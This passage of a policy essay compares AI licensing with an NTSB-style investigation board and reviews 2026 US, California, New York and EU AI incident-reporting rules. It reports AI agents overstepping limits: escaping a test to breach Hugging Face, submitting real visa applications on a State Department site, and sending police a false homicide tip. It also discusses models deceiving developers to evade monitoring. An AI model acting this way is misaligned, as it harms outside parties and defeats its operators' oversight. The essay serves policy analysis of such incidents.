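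They point out that drug regulation developed in this way. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but officials could not block a medicine before its release until 1938. Those 32 years also count against Salvador's claim that any regulator with the power to order a recall is an approval regulator "in all but name". In 1937 the government could track down the poisonous antibacterial once people had started dying, and it sent out nearly all the FDA's inspectors to do so. But it had no power to stop the manufacturer from shipping 633 crates of the medicine, which the company had checked only for flavor, appearance and fragrance.

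The same history shows the danger of learning slowly. Carpenter and Ezell concede that an incremental approach could fail badly if the most severe AI risks came first, since a country might not recover well enough to apply the lesson. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. If so, a government could try a limited form of approval and drop it if it worked badly, although an industry that expects the government to drop a rule has less reason to prepare for it.

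### What Washington chose in 2026

Hassett's idea in May of clearing AI models like drugs did not become policy. The White House has said there will be no "FDA for AI". It instead adopted a period of early access for the government, on its second attempt. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recounts that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

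The two versions differed mainly in how long the government could hold a model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The order President Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. This period comes before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who get it early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

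The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the tests using classified benchmarks, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, a law firm, 2026). Secrecy helps because developers cannot train a model to pass tests they have never seen. But the order is mainly about cybersecurity. It also sets up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to find and fix software flaws, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The government has no veto, so a developer may release the model after the 30 days regardless of the test results.

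The accord of September 29 relies even more on the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House. They agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls were working, and have a committee of each company's board read the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

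Trump also said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Carpenter had suggested in January 2024 that much of AI regulation might come to consist of labs and models monitoring one another. But under the steps reported from the accord, each company mainly examines itself, with an auditor's help, rather than the other companies. Such an audit can show a board that the company follows its own rules, but it doesn't show the public whether those rules are strict enough. No outsider can stop a release based on the audit's findings.

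Some of the signatories have supported more than this. Salvador lists Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who publicly supported approval regulation in 2023. Anthropic has since proposed FAA-style testing for frontier models. The comparison makes sense for a company that would rather meet known requirements than depend on a reviewer's overall judgment. But frontier AI still lacks a list of such requirements, while the FAA's rules for large passenger aircraft contain thousands of detailed conditions that engineers worked out over decades. At the September meeting, Amodei said that the risks were very real and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Proposals in Congress include Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board.

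### Who gains from a license

Critics of licensing include the Cato Institute, the Center for Data Innovation and the American Enterprise Institute, think tanks generally wary of regulating technology. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, in an article quoted by the AI Now Institute, called an FDA for algorithms a recipe for "technological stagnation". On the other side, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, told a Senate committee in April 2023 that "we need a licensing regime". Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, joined a call in 2019 for FDA-style trials of algorithms.

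A common objection is that only large companies can afford to comply. Salvador considers this a "shallow" problem because the computation threshold exempts everyone else. A company that can spend a hundred million dollars training a model can also afford the legal costs of complying.

That answer works only while the threshold marks the frontier, which it will not do for long. Salvador notes in *Certified Safe* that the best model of 2021, with 280 billion parameters, did worse on a standard test than a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023. As methods improve, developers can build dangerous models with less computation. If the agency keeps the threshold where it is, it will miss some of these models, but if it lowers the threshold, it will cover smaller companies and the objection becomes serious. Altman's alternative, a threshold based on capabilities, avoids this problem, but then somebody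 has to test a model to find out whether it needs a license.

A related worry is that the leading companies want licensing because it would protect them. Microsoft lobbied for a licensing scheme, and the AI Now Institute asks whether one would favor incumbents. The institute also warns about the FDA's reliance on company fees and about officials who move between the agency and the industry.

These are good reasons to fund an AI agency from general taxation and make it publish its reasoning, but weaker reasons to prefer the present arrangement. A court can hold even a captured agency to at least some legal duties, whereas under the accord the companies set up the controls, work with the auditors and receive the reports.

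### Political control

A government that can refuse a license can also use that power against companies it dislikes. Even without refusing, officials could badly harm a company by asking for one more test, because a few months can decide who leads the field.

Licensing also poses a danger to speech, because models answer questions about politics, history and religion. Even well-intentioned rules could create this problem. Salvador's plan would have the agency set requirements on misinformation and bias as well as on catastrophic harms, so officials would have to decide which statements count as misinformation. The AI Now Institute expects companies to challenge premarket rules under the First Amendment. It suggests that a rule about selling a product may hold up better in court than one about marketing it, and marketing is what triggers the FDA's authority.

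Defenders of licensing can answer much of this criticism by proposing limits on the agency's power. Its requirements could cover only dangers such as help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and loss of control over the model, and exclude political content. Congress could set a deadline for decisions, require written reasons and let companies appeal to a court. A deadline would make it harder for the agency to punish a company by delay, though deadlines also cause problems, as the dispute over last-minute drug approvals shows.

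Officials can also put political pressure on developers without a licensing system. Under the June order, they can test a model against benchmarks that its developer is not allowed to see. A company that depends on government contracts may feel unable to decline the tests, and if officials press it to hold a model back, it has no formal decision to appeal. Licensing gives the government more power, but a legal procedure makes that power easier to see and challenge. Which of these effects matters more depends largely on how much one trusts the courts to act quickly.

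### Foreign and open-weight models

An American licensing requirement would not bind developers in other countries. An agency could forbid American companies to sell an unlicensed foreign model, but it could not easily stop people from using one over the internet. People would also lose the benefits of a useful model while it waited for approval. If the rules were strict enough to slow American developers, countries with looser rules might take the lead. Salvador rates this threat to American leadership as another "deep" challenge.

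A domestic license could still reduce the risk from the companies it covers, which is a large share of the total risk if those companies have the most capable models. This argument weakens as foreign developers catch up. The European precedent in drugs is somewhat encouraging, but that change took decades.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and once people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw it or enforce the limits on its deployment card. The agency's only real chance to act is before release, so approval has its clearest advantage over investigation with these models, though mistakes in approval would also last longest. A careful agency might refuse most of the powerful open-weight models. Researchers and small companies that depend on free models would then lose a lot, and people who wanted an unlicensed model could look for one abroad.

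### Who would do the testing

Good testers are scarce, and the companies an agency would oversee can pay them much more than the agency can. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI with banking, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Those examiners also work with detailed reports that banks must file every quarter, while AI developers document their models inconsistently and have reasons to share little.

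Salvador replies that an AI agency would have far fewer products to examine. The FDA oversees about 30,000 medical products and 40,000 facilities, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Even so, each model would need specialists in biology, computer security and machine learning, who would have to start again with every major version. The June order addresses the shortage by borrowing the NSA's experts, which is sensible for computer security but does not help much with biology. Salvador calls the staffing question "blurry", meaning that nobody yet has the evidence to say how serious the problem is.

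## How the NTSB investigates an accident

The NTSB eases the shortage of experts by borrowing them from the companies whose products were involved in the accident. It had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), and it takes on more than 1,300 new cases a year in the United States. Companies cooperate partly because the law requires it, and partly because the board cannot fine them and people suing them for damages may not use its conclusions in court.

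### From the first call to the wreckage

An airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident. Part 830 of Title 49 of the federal regulations defines an accident as an event on a flight that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. The airline must also immediately report certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. Because the regulation lists these incidents, an airline has little room to decide that one was too minor to report.

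Until investigators take over, the airline has to preserve the wreckage, the recorders and its flight and maintenance records. People at the site may move wreckage only to reach the injured, protect the public or prevent further damage to the evidence. If the Attorney General concludes, after consulting the NTSB's chair, that someone may have caused the crash deliberately, the FBI takes the lead.

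The board sends a team led by an investigator-in-charge to a major accident. Specialists each lead a group on one subject, such as engines, air traffic control or human performance. A board member may go along to brief the press. Each group's leader writes a factual report for the public and a separate analysis that staff use to draft the board's report. When a small private plane crashes, one investigator often handles the whole case.

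Airliners carry one recorder that logs measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, and another that records voices and other sounds in the cockpit. The board's engineers can recover data from badly damaged recorders and also examine phones and other electronics found at the site. They completed work on 529 devices in 2025, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

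### Borrowing the manufacturer's engineers

Because the board's specialists cannot know every aircraft as well as its designers, the board invites manufacturers, operators and unions to supply experts, who work in its groups and under its direction. This is called the party system. A party's staff, activities or products must have been involved in the accident, and the party must have useful technical knowledge. After an airliner crash, the parties usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA has a right to take part.

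The rules bar anyone who represents claimants or insurers from being a party, and a party may not send a lawyer as its representative. Bereaved families therefore cannot take part in the investigation, though the board briefs them on its progress. Parties agree that only the board may release information about the investigation. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had published its own account of what happened. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw.

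The party system creates a conflict of interest. A manufacturer wants to know what failed, but it may owe millions of dollars if its own product did. The parties can check one another to some extent. A pilots' union, for example, has good reason to question a manufacturer's claim that the crew made a mistake. But no party represents the passengers, and the parties see evidence long before the families' lawyers do. The main safeguard is that parties help establish the facts and may send the board proposed findings, but do not take part in deciding the cause.

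If a company or witness refuses to cooperate, the board can issue a subpoena for testimony or documents and ask a federal court to enforce it.

### From the evidence to the recommendations

The board puts the factual reports, interview transcripts and other evidence in a public docket, so outsiders can check its reasoning. It may also hold an investigative hearing, where its staff and the parties question witnesses in public. Staff then draft a report. The board's members (five when no seat is vacant) discuss the draft at a public meeting and vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. The probable cause can include several failures by several organizations.

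From 2016 to 2020, the reports that went to the board's members for approval came out an average of 20.3 months after the event, according to a staff memo in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022). If a danger needs immediate action, the board can issue urgent recommendations while the investigation continues.

Section 1135 of Title 49 of the US Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation to the department in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must say whether the department will carry it out in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for any action and reasons for any refusal. This covers the FAA, which is part of the department. The section does not require the Army or a private manufacturer to reply, although the board asks them to.

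### Why people talk to investigators

A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt has good reasons to keep quiet, and so does the mechanic's employer. Congress removed one of those reasons in section 1154(b) of Title 49, which bars anyone from using any part of a board accident report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident it describes. Under the board's rules, its investigations also have no opposing sides and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities.

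The law separately forbids the board to release cockpit audio, because pilots might object to being recorded if television stations could broadcast their last words. The board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts instead.

These protections cover only the board's conclusions. Lawyers may use the investigators' factual reports and question the investigators under oath about what they saw. The FAA can open an enforcement case, and prosecutors can bring charges. The board also assigns responsibility in the ordinary sense of the word, often bluntly. A company that cooperates can expect public criticism if it deserves it, but the families' lawyers will have to prove their case without the board's conclusions.

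### Confidential reports to NASA

Aviation has a separate system for events in which nobody was hurt. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

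The FAA set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot penalize anyone, began running it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports. NASA's analysts may call to ask for details. They then remove the names, send back a dated slip as proof of the report, and add the anonymous account to a public database. They also warn the FAA and others of urgent hazards.

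The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who send them, unless they concern an accident or a crime. There is also a limited safe harbor, a promise that honest and prompt reporting will lead to a lighter penalty or none. Suppose that a pilot strays into restricted airspace, reports it to NASA, and the FAA learns of the violation from radar. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if the pilot

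- reported within ten days,
- broke the rule by accident,
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence, and
- has had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years.

Airlines and the government later extended this approach to sharing flight data. Warren Randolph, the acting head of the NTSB's aviation office, traces the effort to a series of accidents in the 1990s. AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that organizations had to know that sharing information would not lead to enforcement action. Voluntary reports, like reports of drug side effects, are better at revealing a hazard than at measuring it.

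### Workload and results

| The NTSB in figures | |
| --- | --- |
| Regular budget, requested for fiscal 2027 | $145 million |
| New cases a year | More than 1,300 domestic and about 450 foreign |
| Teams or investigators sent to domestic sites, 2025 | 242 |
| Investigation reports, 2025 | 1,436, of which the board's members adopted 18 |
| New recommendations, 2025 | 131, including 14 urgent ones |
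| Recommendations still open, September 2025 | 1,143 |

The board has closed more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967, and it says that recipients carried out 82% of them, a high share for advice that nobody has to follow. But the figure leaves out recommendations that are still open, some of which have been open for years. Results with the FAA since 2000 look somewhat worse. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that the board had either closed nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA because the agency's response was unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after another crash.

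### The collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet with 64 people aboard was approaching Runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying along the Potomac River on a published helicopter route. A controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. The NTSB later told a congressional committee that the crew replied that they had the traffic in sight and would keep clear of it. The aircraft collided at 8:48 p.m., about half a mile from the airport, and all 67 people aboard died.

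The board formed 13 groups, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026), an article for the pilots' union. Within weeks, investigators found that a helicopter on this route could pass as little as 75 feet from a landing plane. In March the board urged the FAA to close part of the route whenever planes were landing on Runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction, and to find a permanent alternative. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy agreed the day the board announced this, with exceptions such as presidential and lifesaving flights, according to AP's *NTSB urges ban on some helicopter flights at Washington airport* (2025).

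The investigators had also looked for earlier close calls. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings and had 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters, about 13 a day. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, according to Michigan Public (2025). Records from 2011 through 2024 showed that at least once a month a helicopter came close enough to an airliner to trigger its collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend, according to The Aviationist's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report on Potomac River Mid-Air Collision* (2025).

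The FAA already had access to these data. According to FlightGlobal, Homendy, the board's chair, said they came from a voluntary reporting system. The board's staff also studied radar and aircraft position records. "The data was there," Duffy said, but nobody had analyzed it effectively. The risk is clearer in hindsight. John Cox, a safety consultant who had flown into the airport since the 1970s, told AP that he sometimes got alerts about helicopters and could usually see that they would pass behind him. Pilots and controllers can get used to warnings that have never been followed by an accident. But cockpit alarms at one airport every month for more than a decade should have prompted a review, and local controllers had also warned the FAA about the conflict.

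The board held a three-day hearing that summer, with 33 hours of testimony, and published more than 19,000 pages of evidence. On January 27, 2026, two days short of a year after the crash, its members approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Their statement of probable cause, quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, began with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. They also cited the FAA's failure to review such routes or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's routine reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another.

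The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) summarizes the other findings. The jet's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but it does not issue instructions to climb or descend so close to the ground. Radio messages to the helicopter were partly blocked. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff had not noticed that the helicopters routinely flew above the permitted altitude.

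Most of the recommendations went to the FAA, and eight went to the Army. The NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to create a public database of close encounters, with an objective definition of what counts as one, and to design helicopter routes with vertical separation from planes landing or taking off. It asked the Army to survey its pilots about why they used safety reporting systems so little.

### The argument over Congress's bills

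The most expensive recommendation was to require ADS-B In, the collision-warning equipment, which the board had asked for before 2025. The FAA would not agree, so attention turned to two bills, the Senate's ROTOR Act and the House's ALERT Act.

In February 2026 the board said it could not support the House bill. The NTSB (2026) wrote to the responsible committees that the bill would address only a few of its recommendations and would not require ADS-B In as widely as the board wanted. It also published a comparison of the bill and the recommendations. After consulting the board, the committees revised the bill. In March, the board said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new version would address its recommendations once the agencies had completed the required work.

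But the two chambers still had to agree on a single bill, and they left for the summer without one. In July, Homendy (2026) wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the serious gaps. In November, the negotiators agreed on ADS-B In but were still working on the military provisions, according to Walsh (2026) in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*.

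The committees announced a final agreement on December 7, more than 22 months after the collision, but Congress still had to pass the bill. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the merged bill would require ADS-B In, narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position, and order reviews of helicopter routes nationwide. Daleo (2026) reports in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* that the bill would fulfill some of the board's recommendations.

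The board's independence is the best evidence for the NTSB model here. The FAA had approved the helicopter route and was responsible for reviewing it, so if it had run the investigation, it would have been investigating itself. Congress took the board out of the Transportation Department in 1974 to avoid this kind of conflict. The victims' families and members of Congress could also check each draft of the law against the board's published recommendations.

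The case is much less encouraging about learning from near misses. Aviation has confidential reporting, radar records and legal protection for people who report problems, yet 67 people died before anyone with authority acted on the pattern of near misses. Investigators found that pattern in weeks. A new reporting system for AI could fail in the same way if nobody has the job of analyzing the reports. The collision is also a warning for supporters of licensing, because the FAA already had the power to close the route.

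### What the method depends on

Investigators can use recordings only if someone installed the recorders before the accident. In October 2024 a streetcar in Somerville, Massachusetts, derailed after its operator passed a stop signal and went 26 mph over the speed limit. The streetcar had no cameras facing the operator or the track, and the board could not determine why the operator made these mistakes. The transit agency began installing cameras the following April. Even a working recorder may not keep the evidence long enough. When an Alaska Airlines flight lost a door plug in 2024, investigators had no cockpit audio because the recorder had overwritten it.

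A crash also leaves a physical site. Investigators can close it off, collect the parts and take them to a laboratory, where engineers from several parties can examine the same parts. The wreckage stays the same while they study it. If other aircraft of the same model are still flying, investigators can inspect them for the same fault.

The board can investigate thoroughly because major accidents are rare and hard to hide. Its members adopted only 18 reports in 2025, and staff completed the rest under delegated authority. Even so, a 20-page appendix to the NTSB's annual report lists accidents, most of them on railroads, for which it did not complete an investigation.

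The NTSB model also requires a regulator that can turn a finding into a rule for everyone. Boeing can fix its own aircraft, but it cannot redesign a helicopter route or make other manufacturers install a warning system. By InvestigateTV's count, the board has made 1,752 aviation recommendations since 2000, 1,396 of them to the FAA.

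## Which AI events must be reported, and to whom

An AI incident can go unnoticed for months, even by the company that built the model, whereas the NTSB rarely has trouble finding out that an airliner has crashed. In May and August 2026, one of Anthropic's models filed visa applications on a live State Department website, and the public learned of it only when the company disclosed it in October. An investigation board for AI would therefore depend on laws that specify which events developers must report, how soon, and to whom.

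The aviation rule lists many of the events that must be reported, such as a fire in flight. AI laws mostly define reportable events by the harm done or the risk revealed, so a developer has to judge whether an event qualifies before any official knows about it.

### The rules in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident":

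- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

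A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. Developers have 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

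New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a list of reportable events similar to California's but allows only 72 hours to report them. The act also set up an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law, as Matias and Zhang (2026) explain in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline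 is shorter for a breach than for a death, presumably because a quick warning may stop a breach from spreading.

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would create a federal duty to report. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) dates from June. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July, and its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

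| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; police or a similar agency for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's list | 72 hours | DIGIT | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
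| EU, AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Death, other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Four kinds of event, one of which requires actual harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | A new Under Secretary of Commerce; police or a similar agency for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation per day |
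| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Attempts to evade control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days, or sooner if harm is imminent | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per violation per day |

### The FRONTIER Act's triggers

The FRONTIER Act keeps California's four categories but drops the condition of death or injury from two of them. A developer would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. Deception of the developer would also be reportable without harm, but only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the fourth category requires harm, which must result from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

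This would make many more events reportable, but it is hard to say how many, because the bill does not define "loss of control". The phrase could cover an agent that leaves its test environment, or only a model that its developer cannot shut down. Under the narrower reading, a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent it was able to switch off. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's cosponsors, wanted to add language on containment after the Hugging Face breach and was pushing for a committee vote in September. The House had referred the bill to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

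The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The report has to state only the date, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation. Three days is too short for most investigations, so a brief first report makes sense, but the bill does not require a fuller one later. The AI Incident Reporting Act does require follow-up reports as the developer learns more, and the first report under that act must include what the company knows about the cause.

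The FRONTIER Act also gives the Under Secretary, who must review every incident report from a developer, very little power to check those reports. The reporting provisions include no power to subpoena documents, demand logs or question staff. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the reporting rules, but someone would first need a reason to suspect a violation. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to give a licensed outside organization access to their records and personnel. That organization would assess whether the company manages its risks adequately, rather than investigate why a particular model did what it did.

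Moran's bill allows officials to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath to check whether a company has complied with the reporting law. An official could use these powers to find out whether a developer had hidden an incident, and might learn the cause in the process, but the bill does not require anyone to establish the cause or publish it.

Other developers would learn little from the FRONTIER Act's reports, which would be confidential. From January 2028, Congress would receive an annual summary with the incidents anonymized and combined. The summary would leave out anything that might compromise a developer's trade secrets, security or methods of preventing risk. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how an agent broke out could help someone repeat it. But engineers at other companies need to know which safeguard failed, and they could not learn that from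 a total for the year.

The bill would displace state rules on reporting these risks. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan lists the laws of California and New York and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. In exchange, Californians would get a broader list of reportable events and a shorter deadline. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. Reporting under the bill seems meant mainly to inform officials, including the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model in an emergency under a separate section.

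### What the federal guidance counts as an incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives the most careful American definition of an AI incident so far. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term federal agencies have had to use for artificial intelligence since an executive order in September 2026, and it does not mean a more advanced kind of system.

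The document defines a control incident as a significant, "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaks the limits its operator has set or weakens the operator's ability to oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys a command that a criminal hid in a web page, the agencies do not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. An event can qualify during development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company.

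The agencies distinguish a control incident, which an AI system causes, from a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its information. A single event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without instruction. It is only a control incident when an agent makes an unauthorized payment, contacts outsiders without permission, or moves a physical machine in a way its operator did not allow. Existing rules on cyberattacks might not cover these last three actions, because none involves a break-in.

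A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent finds a password it should not have and tries to log in to an outside system, but a firewall stops it. That could be an incident or a near miss, depending on how much the attempt had already compromised the operator's limits. The guidance leaves a standard method for scoring severity to future work, and without one, two companies could report the same behavior quite differently.

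The practices are voluntary and include telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Reports of incidents and near misses, also voluntary, go to NIST, the NSA and CISA, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on an earlier workshop with more than 400 participants. That report still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work, along with determining who is responsible when a developer, a business deploying the model and a user are all involved.

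The White House took a much firmer line a few days before the guidance appeared. Its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm, according to Hoefer. It then assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, but officials had yet to design it in October. The task force was also concerned with jailbreaks, in which a person gets a model to ignore its safeguards, but the three agencies' definition excludes actions that an attacker directed. The task force's demand also lacks what a statute would provide, such as a fixed deadline and enforcement by a court.

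### Three events from 2026

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. This fits SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. An agent could break into any number of companies without the incidents having to be reported, if nobody was hurt and the damage was not catastrophic. OpenAI notified EU authorities, whose code of practice specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

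The breach would probably qualify under the FRONTIER Act if "loss of control" includes an escape from a test. It also fits the federal definition of a control incident, since the agents went well beyond the limits of the test. Moran's bill is less clear, because it covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems but exempts some behavior that a developer brings out solely through a test designed for that purpose. A company testing hacking skills might claim the exemption. The better reading is that a test meant to produce hacking inside a closed environment was not designed to produce an attack on a real company, but Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the bill.

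Anthropic told a model to complete a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself, according to Hoefer.

This looks like a control incident, because the model left the practice environment and acted on a live government service. It was not a cyberattack in the usual sense, since no one broke into anything, and it falls outside SB 53 because nobody was hurt. The harm was trivial, but the same mistake could be much more serious if, for example, an agent meant to use a practice copy of a payment system found the real one. A board would want to hear about the visa forms for that reason, but it could not rely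 on the state laws to make that happen.

In the third case, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The model submitted the tip in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police department early the next month. The police complained of a delay of about two months before the company found the tip and warned them.

Most of that delay came before detection. None of the American deadlines in the table would have shortened that part, because they all start when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe that one has happened. If the tip had been reportable in California, Anthropic could have met the deadline by reporting it within 15 days of discovery, even though the police had held the false information since July. A 72-hour deadline might have brought the notice forward by several days. Shortening the rest of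 the delay would take a rule that makes developers monitor what their agents do, including in tests, and check the records promptly.

The police also needed the warning more than any regulator did, because a false tip can send detectives after an innocent person. The FRONTIER Act would send its 72-hour report to the Commerce Department and would require a 24-hour report to law enforcement only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal guidance tells companies to coordinate with affected parties, but they are free to ignore it. A duty to tell the victim would be simple to add and would sometimes prevent more harm than a report to an agency.

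### What GovAI would change

GovAI's policy brief, written by Zaheed Kara and published in September, points out that the public had learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. Reporting laws were already in force in several places. Besides the Hugging Face breach, the brief mentions an attempt by agents to slip malicious code into open-source software, and a break-in at one or more large technology companies. It makes seven recommendations:

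1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution, so that investigators can tell which agent was responsible.
5. Specify what data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Encourage candid, early reporting by trying out safe-harbor arrangements.
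7. Require developers to plan fixes, follow up to make sure they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The FRONTIER Act meets the second recommendation fairly well, since incident reports must include whether the event arose from internal use, and larger developers must also send regular summaries of the risks from that use. It does not require independent investigations of incidents or reports of near misses. Moran's bill includes near misses and offers strong legal protection, but it does not ensure that anyone investigates the cause. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

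Reporting by outsiders depends on attribution. A company that finds an intruder on its servers may not know that the intruder is an AI agent, let alone whose. It would report a cyberattack to the police or to CISA, and the agent's developer would learn of the attack only if it found the activity in its own logs.

### Too many reports, or too few

Near misses are the hardest part of the list to put into law. Moran's bill covers an event that was reasonably likely to cause serious harm and failed to do so "only because of circumstances unrelated to" the developer's safeguards. A near miss therefore has to be reported only if luck prevented the harm. If an agent got past three controls and the fourth stopped it, the company would not have to report it as a near miss, although an investigator would want to know about the first three. The near misses around Washington's airport were still warnings,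 even though safeguards such as collision alarms and pilots looking out of the window had worked.

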